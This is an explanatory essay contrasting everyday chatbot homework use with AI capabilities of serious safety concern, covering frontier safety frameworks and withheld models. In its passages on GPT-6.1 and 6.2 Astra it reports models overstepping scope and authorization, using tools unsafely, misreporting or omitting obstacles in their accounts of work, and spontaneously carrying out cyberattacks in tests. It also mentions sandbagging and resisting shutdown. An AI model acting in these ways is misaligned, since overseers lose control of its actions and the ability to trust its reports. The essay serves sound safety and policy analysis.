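# Telling an AI That Writes Book Reports from AI Capabilities That Warrant Serious Safety Concern

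## One model, many uses: what is being distinguished

A general-purpose AI model can handle many kinds of task, from writing essays to writing program code. Hundreds of millions of people use such models through chatbots, mostly to get advice, look things up and fix their prose. The companies that build the models, and a growing number of governments, treat some of their abilities as dangerous, chiefly skill at breaking into computer systems and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who wants to regulate AI, or just decide how much to worry about it, has to say where ordinary use stops and serious concern starts. People disagree about this a good deal, partly because the same model can be used for both ordinary and dangerous tasks.

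A pupil with a book report on *Frankenstein* due on Monday asks a chatbot for 500 words on the novel's themes and gets them a few seconds later.

### How the report gets written

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives a simplified description of the mechanics. The software splits the pupil's request into tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model takes that string and returns a probability for every token that could come next, written p(next token | all tokens so far). The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. A 500-word report takes about 670 rounds.

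The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This sets the model's billions of numerical weights and gives it a fairly narrow ability to continue whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer tunes those weights so that the model continues a request with a good answer. The tuning uses example answers to copy, grades from a second model, or automatic checks against known solutions. Developers also use this stage to make the model less likely to give answers they consider harmful.

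Neither stage has a separate step for book reports. The training text includes many essays about novels, along with program code, contracts and chemistry, and one set of weights learns to continue all of it. The model writes a book report only because a pupil asks for one. A developer who wants a model that can write essays but can't hack therefore has no component to remove. The developer can leave material out of the training text, train the model to refuse, or put filters around it, and each of these is a matter of degree.

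It takes little to turn the chatbot into an agent, meaning a model with tools and permissions to take a series of actions. A surrounding program lists the available tools, such as a web search or a browser the model can click around in, in the text that the model receives. When the model produces a command in the agreed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished. Developers now train models for this kind of work too, but the same weights can serve as both chatbot and agent. The word "submit" is only text in a chat window, but it hands in the homework when the program carries it out as a command in a browser logged in to the school's website.

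That example is barely hypothetical. The education blogger curmudgucation, in *More Than Half Of U.S. Teens Use Chatbots To Help With Homework*, quotes the sales pitch for an app called Einstein, which promised to log in to Canvas (a platform many schools use for coursework), watch the lectures, write the papers and submit them automatically. At the expensive end of the market, OpenAI demonstrated its agentic model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by having it format a legal contract and build a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

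### How much of this is schoolwork

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in the autumn of 2025. It found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way, while 21% did some of it and 23% a little. About four in ten had used a chatbot to summarize articles, books or videos, the closest thing to a book report that the survey measured, and 35% had used one to edit something they wrote.

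The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that an earlier Pew survey found 26% of teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. The apparent doubling since then is partly due to the question's wording, because the earlier survey asked only about ChatGPT.

It is less clear how often students use AI to cheat. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 59% of teenagers thought pupils at their school did so at least somewhat often. That figure reflects their impressions of classmates, and it seems high next to the one in ten who rely on chatbots for most of their work. Both could be accurate, because a little help can still break the rules.

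Chatterji and colleagues counted messages instead of people. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. An automated classifier sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and 10.2% of the messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. The newsletter forklightning puts that at more than 260 million learning-related messages a day, rising and falling with the school year. Writing of every kind made up 24% of messages in mid-2025, down from 36% a year before, and computer programming made up 4.2%.

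There are two reasons to be cautious about using those numbers to estimate how much homework is ghostwritten. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so it does not cover the pupil with the *Frankenstein* report. It also found that two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to alter text the user supplied, but that share includes a category named "argument or summary generation", which would probably include a book report even if the pupil supplied only a title.

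### Five terms, at school scale

*Capability* means what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. The pupil's one-line request may produce a flat plot summary, but a patient teacher who pastes in the chapters, asks for a draft and sends it back twice with comments may get an excellent essay from the same model. The excellent essay shows the model's capability, so a poor answer to a casual question is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone determined.

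*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. A chatbot that puts an invented quotation in a book report has a bad propensity, and so does an agent that submits the report when the pupil only wanted a draft. Propensities are hard to measure because they change with the situation. OpenAI tested whether models given a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. With the usual product safeguards off, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then ran its own simulations, and the ranking was reversed. GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The results are compatible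 because the tests put the models in different situations, but they make any single figure for how well a model behaves look fairly unreliable.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. For pupils writing book reports, those tools include study guides and web search. To measure a chatbot's uplift, a school could give half a class the chatbot and the other half only the web, then grade the reports blind. If the grades came out equal, the uplift would be zero, even if the chatbot wrote fluently. People who study severe harm make the same comparison to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

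A *threat model* is a stated path from a capability, through a particular actor and steps, to a particular harm. For example, a pupil short of time hands in a report written by a chatbot, the teacher can't tell, and the grade counts. The pupil does this all year and never learns to read a long book. Someone can check each step, and a teacher can stop the sequence by asking the pupil two questions aloud about chapter five. "AI will ruin education" is not a threat model because it gives no steps to check.

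*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. A school might choose a chatbot that comments on drafts but refuses to write them, or one whose logs the teacher can read. These measures change what a user can get out of the underlying model without making it any worse at writing essays, and a pupil may find a way round them.

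### Bad output, bad use, dangerous ability

People arguing about AI often conflate whether the output is bad, whether the use is bad, and whether the ability behind it could contribute to severe harm. These questions can have different answers. A report that gets the ending of *Frankenstein* wrong is bad output, but there is nothing wrong with the use if the pupil only wanted a revision aid. A flawless report handed in as the pupil's own work is good output and a bad use. If the school's IT technician asks the same model to look for security holes in the software that stores the grades, and it finds one, both the output and the use are good, but only this case shows an ability someone could use to do serious damage.

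A teacher who catches the chatbot in a silly mistake, such as confusing Victor Frankenstein with his monster, has a reason to distrust its reports, but may also feel reassured about the larger danger. That reassurance is justified only if the mistake reflects the limit of the model's capability, which a single casual mistake rarely establishes. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* places a chatbot's half-right answer at one end of a road and a machine that wipes out humanity at the other, and asks whether anyone would notice a model nearing the dangerous stretch. The question is fair, but the picture of a single road is misleading, because a model can keep giving half-right answers about novels while it gets very good at something else.

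### Three models that their makers held back

Companies have occasionally judged a model too risky to release, and their stated reasons are useful evidence of what the people closest to the technology feared. A BBC report carried by KBC calls such decisions rare and presents three of them together.

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or messages in someone else's name. It released the model in stages and had put out the full version by the end of that year. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, rejects the view some people now have that the episode was a false alarm. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage says that OpenAI shared lessons at each stage and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. He also objects to the idea that a company should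 release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The fact that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless can't settle how much evidence a company should need before it delays a release.

Seven years later, the worry was about a model's skill at security research. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its new Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group of partners. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's reasoning that the model was so good at this work that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in security directly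 to its broader ability with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weak points.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to select groups, but with limits on what users can do. So the ability that kept Mythos Preview from the public in April was in a public product by June. The split persisted into September, when Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 remained with vetted partners,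 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The most recent case concerns a model's conduct. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes tests in which the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, the habit of giving up when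 a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model trained to push through obstacles may also push through deliberate restrictions.

OpenAI withheld the successor to GPT-6 Astra because of how it behaved, and evidently not because of its skill at hacking. Astra had already reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks before it withheld the successor.

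Conduct might hold up a release when skill did not because filters and vetted access work by sorting users and requests. They suit a model whose danger depends on who is asking, but they do much less about a model that oversteps while doing a legitimate job for an honest user. Anthropic could sell Mythos with such restrictions, whereas OpenAI had to change its model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions while it worked on the failings.

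GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI promoted it partly on the grounds that its documents "read less like AI", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the problem with honest reporting, which was one of the two reasons it cancelled GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, according to which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how far GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

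Companies gave all of these reasons in public, and their interests may have influenced what they said. Jackson expects some readers to dismiss the Astra decision as advertising for a powerful product, and answers that investors had been reacting badly to safety scares, so the publicity could cost the company money. That seems right for 2026, though it can't prove anyone's motive. Three cases from two companies are also weak evidence of a trend. Still, the shift in concern from text to skill to conduct matches what the models had become able to do. GPT-2 could only produce text, so the danger was in the text, whereas an agent that works for hours with somebody's passwords can do damage that nobody requested.

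### Four places to put the line

People who try to distinguish an AI that writes book reports from one that warrants serious safety concern mostly take one or more of four positions. Some think a model warrants serious concern once it can give real help with a short list of catastrophic acts, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Others think the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on who has it, what tools and permissions they give it, and what defences they face. A third group treats rising general ability as the warning in itself, because dangerous skills arrive along with useful ones, as they did with Mythos, and may arrive before anyone has thought to test for them. A fourth group thinks the AI that writes book reports already warrants serious concern, because everyday use is now causing serious harms such as cheating, dependence and the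 loss of practice in thinking.

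## The view that the line lies at specific capabilities

People who draw the line at specific capabilities start with a catastrophe and ask what someone would need to be able to do to cause it. They then ask whether a model can do that or help with it, regardless of how much the model is also used for book reports.

The idea took its usual form in May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test how a model tends to behave and also to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can perform a step that matters in a threat model. Their candidate capabilities included hacking, acquiring weapons, deception and persuasion. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its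 abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

That assumption is less paranoid than it sounds, given the developer's position just before a release. Hundreds of millions of people are about to get the model, and the developer can't vet them all. Refusals and filters can fail, and a thief who copies the model's files can remove them. The absence of a dangerous ability is a more reliable safeguard. If nobody can get a model to plan the production of a pathogen, the developer doesn't have to rely on vetting users or blocking their requests to prevent that misuse.

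The developer can also test for an ability before release, but it learns about misuse only after release. That is soon enough to respond to most harms. A school that discovers mass cheating in June, for example, can change its exams by September. An engineered epidemic can't be corrected afterwards in the same way.

### From a research paper to company policy

Anthropic turned the idea into a company policy in September 2023. Its first safety framework set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for particular extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a framework built on "critical capability levels". At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds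 for frontier AI*, point out that the promise let companies define a threshold by ability, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use. The companies that had already set thresholds had defined them by ability.

Anthropic sets four thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and use them.
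- A well-funded team could use the model to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, in place of a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred.
- People rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
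- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic plans to keep filters, access controls and security measures in place at the two weapons thresholds regardless of what its rivals do. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented its more demanding proposals as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone.

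Hacking is missing from the four, although Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public three months earlier because of its skill at finding security flaws. The policy didn't rule that out, and Anthropic (2026) made clear in its notes on the 2 April version that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Still, it is odd that one of the best-known cases of a company holding back a model over a dangerous skill involved a skill missing from that company's own list. OpenAI lists hacking but not persuasion. Google DeepMind lists both, having added harmful manipulation in September 2025. All three companies accept the same basic idea but list different skills, so it matters a good deal how each company decides what to list.

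### OpenAI's five tests

The clearest criteria are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means measuring it for each relevant release and preparing safeguards, only if the capability creates a risk that passes five tests:

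1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path by which advanced AI enables a severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could have achieved the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost using the tools of about 2021.
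5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

The fixed date in the fourth test matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with last year's, every release could look like a small addition to what people already had, and a long series of small additions would never meet the test. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

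The second test is strange because a skill can be harmful even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI puts the difficult cases in a separate group for further research. That group includes help with nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study it without classified information. It also includes sandbagging, in which a model underperforms when tested, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. A skill may therefore be missing from the tracked list only because OpenAI doesn't yet know how to test for it.

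Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement pass all five tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels for each. High capabilities could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented new ones.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a threat through connected equipment without human intervention |
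| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

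OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

To decide which level a model has reached, the company tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for something similar. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a way to get better performance from it. An internal group of senior staff then weighs the scores and other evidence, which can include tests by outside experts.

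GPT-6 Astra gives the best evidence that such definitions can affect what a company does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the published problems might have leaked into its training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further flaws that were previously unknown. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control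 of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

So a definition written more than a year earlier helped stop work on an unfinished and commercially valuable model. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and judged the results. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still promising that update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

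### How far an actor is from the harm

The same skill can bring one person much closer to causing a catastrophe and barely help another. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, builds on this point with the image of a gate and a ladder in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, regardless of how much harm would follow. The ladder is the actor's means of reaching that point, such as expertise, money, materials and access.

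Almost anyone who might try to cause serious harm already has some of the means to do it. A state laboratory has most of what it needs and a lone amateur has little, and AI can supply some of what is missing. On this view, an AI skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

Musheno lists six things for evaluators to measure. An invented case at a school shows what each would involve. In it, a 16-year-old wants better grades and has a model that is good at finding security flaws.

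1. The outcome and the point at which it counts as achieved: a changed grade in the official record.
2. The actor and what they already have: a laptop, a little coding and a pupil's login.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens: finding a hole in the software.
4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise: the pupil needs an afternoon where before they would have needed years of study.
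5. The human steps and physical constraints that remain: a teacher may remember giving a C.
6. Whether the same skill also helps the defence: the school's IT technician can use the model to find the hole first.

The answers are different for the technician. She already has an administrator's password, so the model gives her no more access to the grades than she already had.

The distances also vary by field. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can cover most of the distance by itself. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Musheno describes a study in which researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This is a real advance, but it took experts, specially tuned models and a lot of screening, so it probably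 helps a well-equipped laboratory far more than an amateur. Nuclear weapons are even further off because a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply the centrifuges.

To use the ladder, evaluators would need to know what a terrorist group can already do, which an AI company can mostly only guess. Nobody has a scale for how much one more rung would help the group. CSIS's six items are most useful as questions to ask about a test score. For example, a company's report that a model "outperformed experts" on a biology test gives some information about the third item but very little about the other five.

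### Novel threats and "boring AI"

If only a few abilities are dangerous, lawmakers could leave most AI to ordinary law. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues for this approach in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Frazier separates abilities that intensify a familiar problem from those that make something possible for the first time or let many people do what only a few well-resourced groups could do before. The second group includes designing biological weapons and running cyberattacks without human direction. Frazier puts deepfakes, bias and misinformation in the first group and thinks existing law could deal with them after modest changes.

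Frazier calls the least alarming systems "boring AI", a category that includes productivity tools, scheduling software for health care and educational tutors. A chatbot that helps with book reports clearly belongs in it. Frazier accepts that boring AI may cause harm, but thinks consumer protection and anti-discrimination law can handle it. Part of the argument is that large companies can afford compliance departments to deal with broad AI rules and small ones often can't, so broad rules would protect the incumbents while lawmakers neglected the new threats.

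Frazier treats privacy as a doubtful case. Privacy law mostly relies on people agreeing to the collection of their data, but a model can infer depression from how someone writes, or pregnancy from what they buy. People never agreed to reveal those things and may not know them yet themselves. Frazier considers this a genuine leap but allows that reasonable people might see only a familiar problem getting worse. Frazier concludes that the distinction should guide regulators without binding them.

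That concession applies beyond privacy. Retailers were already inferring pregnancy from purchases with ordinary statistics in the early 2010s. Whether something is new depends largely on how it is described. A deepfake counts as new if it is described as "a convincing video of anybody, made by anybody, in a minute", but not if it is described as "a faked picture". OpenAI's fourth test works better here because it relies on questions about scale, actor and cost, which can be answered.

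Sorting AI by product is also a problem because a tutoring app and a hacking tool may run on the same model. A regulator who exempts the tutoring app hasn't yet decided anything about that model. Frazier's proposal works best if the extra rules apply to the model's dangerous abilities and the app stays under ordinary law. Frazier suggests much the same in recommending that Congress adopt controls specific to particular capabilities.

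### Four tasks put through the tests

OpenAI hasn't published verdicts on individual tasks like these, but its five tests would probably sort them as follows.

| Task | Plausible path to severe harm | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book report | No | Yes, as schoolwork | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Persuasive scam email | Only through mass fraud | Partly | No for one email, arguable for a campaign | In cost and scale | Mostly no | Severe |
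| Expert laboratory troubleshooting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Depends on who gets the help | Yes | Net new |
| Unaided intrusion into a network | Yes | Yes | If the system is critical | Yes, if the target is well defended | Often | Net new |

On this view, writing book reports clearly falls below the line. Nobody has described how an essay on *Frankenstein* could lead to thousands of deaths, and writing a better essay does not make such deaths more likely.

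The scam email is harder to classify. One email may ruin one victim, which falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The total losses from a campaign that reached millions might meet that definition, but the damage would build up over months, giving banks, police and email providers time to respond. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it removed persuasion from its list in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need solutions from society at large and that the risks don't fit its criteria for severe harm.

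Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to handle part of the problem, but thinks OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion in the research group. That seems right. A model that persuasive could talk an engineer into opening a dam, so it would easily meet the severity test. The scam email stays below the line because current models are far less persuasive than that, which is a reason to keep measuring persuasion. OpenAI does cover harmful manipulation in a separate document on legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026.

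The value of a model's help with laboratory troubleshooting depends on who gets it. A professional virologist with a failed culture can ask a colleague, so a model that gives the same advice adds little. Someone with one year of biology has no such colleague, and OpenAI's High level concerns this kind of user. A high score on a troubleshooting test shows that the advice is good, but trials so far are mixed on whether a beginner can act on it.

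People broke into networks long before 2021, and self-spreading programs did it unattended, usually through holes the owner could have closed. Breaking into a well-defended system without a skilled person directing the attack is different, because the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of skilled attackers. Evaluators would learn almost nothing from an attack on a neglected school server. A model that can break into many well-defended critical systems without skilled direction has reached the Critical level.

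Even the companies' capability thresholds refer to a particular kind of user or target. These last two cases depend heavily on whether the user is a "beginner" and whether the target is "well-defended," and neither word describes the model.

### Five steps at even odds

Most dangerous-capability evaluations cover one part of a longer process. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It matters how many of these stages a model helps with.

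Suppose an attack needs five steps, a group has a 50% chance at each, and success at one step has no bearing on the others. The group must get through all five, so the chances multiply:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A group that must complete five independent steps, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the group's chance at one step to 90%, its overall chance rises to about 6% (0.9 × 0.5⁴). If the model raises all five steps to 90%, the overall chance is about 59% (0.9⁵).

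A test of the one improved step would make the increase in risk look much larger than it is. The score would jump from 50% to 90%, while the chance of a successful attack would rise by less than three percentage points. That would still nearly double the chance, which could matter a lot if success means an epidemic.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. Suppose the model raises the chance of success at every step from 50% to only 60%. No single test result would worry anyone much, but the overall chance of success reaches nearly 8%, which is higher than the large improvement at one step achieved. Anyone who tests the steps one at a time and looks for a big jump will miss this.

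Which step the model improves also matters. If a group has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, its overall chance of success is under 1%. Raising the weak step to 50% increases that overall chance to about 33%, roughly fifty times as high. The same improvement would help a group far less if it struggled at every step. This is why CSIS wants evaluators to identify the bottleneck and the actor before they interpret a score.

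All of this assumes that the steps are independent, but they rarely are. People who are good at one laboratory technique tend to be good at the next. Suppose half the groups are competent and have a 90% chance of success at every step, while the other half have a 10% chance. Averaged over all the groups, each step still succeeds 50% of the time, so separate tests of the steps would give the same results as before. But about 30% of the groups would complete the attack, almost all of them from the competent half, compared with the 3% calculated by multiplying the averages.

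The calculation also allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries, a 50% chance becomes 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five steps rises to about 51%. An agent probing a copy of some software on its own computer can retry with little time or effort. In a laboratory, each try may take weeks and use up materials that are hard to buy without drawing attention.

Other kinds of dependence between steps lower the odds of success. A failed purchase may bring the police, which ends the attempt however good the group's chances were at the later steps. A culture may pass every check at one stage but carry contamination that ruins the next.

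A model's help is also unlikely to be confined to one step. Troubleshooting is useful wherever something goes wrong, so a model that is good at it may raise the chance of success at every stage of the laboratory work. Evaluators who find that a model helps a lot with one step should therefore suspect that it helps with the others, and test more of the process before they treat the 6% as reassuring.

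### Setting the limit by risk

The calculations above end in a probability of harm, and one could draw the line at that probability. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm without mentioning what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

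Other industries already work this way. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

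Koessler and colleagues consider this the more principled approach, because people care about the harm, and a capability is only one of its causes. A company that has committed to a number in advance will also find it harder to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. And a limit on risk leaves open how a company meets it, so it doesn't lock in safeguards that may soon be out of date.

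The weakness of risk thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate. Aviation engineers have decades of flights and failures to work from, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. A company could produce a conveniently low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, which Koessler and colleagues think is ultimately a job for regulators. For now, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

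The five-step example shows how that would work and why it is hard to do. Suppose a society decided to tolerate one successful attack every ten years on average, and one group tried each year. The limit would then be a 10% chance of success per attempt. A model that raised the chance of success at one step to 90% would keep the overall chance under the limit, at about 6%. A model that did the same for two steps would bring it just over, to 10.1%, so the capability threshold belongs at strong help with any two steps. But if two groups tried each year, the limit would be 5% per attempt, and strong help with a single step would exceed it. The right capability threshold therefore depends on how many groups try each year, and nobody knows that number.

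Anthropic's current policy combines the two approaches. Once a model passes the lower weapons threshold, the policy recommends that its developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is in effect a risk threshold without a number. Judgements about capability and risk can differ, as they did in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

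## The view that risk depends on use and surroundings, not on the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. That setting includes facts about the user and the target, such as whether the user is a beginner and whether the target is well-defended. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that can't be misused to building a computer that can't be used for bad things.

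Narayanan and Kapoor think that testers who ask whether a model can be misused will always find that it can, so this finding is little help in deciding whether to release the model. They do not claim that AI is harmless.

### The same words, honest and dishonest

Their main example is phishing, which uses emails to trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to click a link. Many honest emails do the same. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which a fraudster doesn't need to show the model when asking for help with the wording. So a developer could only be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing emails at all.

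In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to whole attacks. In their example, an attacker searches social media for personal details, picks out employees who have revealed a lot, has a model write to each of them, and uses the passwords they send back to exploit their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider none of these tasks inherently malicious, because the plan that joins them exists only in the attacker's own program. That seems right about the first three tasks but wrong about the last, since there is rarely an honest reason to log in with harvested passwords. However, the attacker can do that step without a model.

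The same goes for the book report. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 500 enthusiastic words on a new novel. One pupil may want them as a sample answer to study before an exam. Another may hand them in as homework, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a misuse that a model can't recognise. A marketing firm may post them on a bookshop's website under an invented name, and post 40 variations under other invented names. The text could be identical in each case. The cases differ in the school's rules, the name on the text and the number of accounts, which the teacher or the bookshop is much better placed to check than the developer.

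Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be "downstream" of the model, where someone would use its output to do harm. Defences against phishing would be email scanners, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. A bookshop could guard against fake reviews by accepting reviews only from people who had bought the book.

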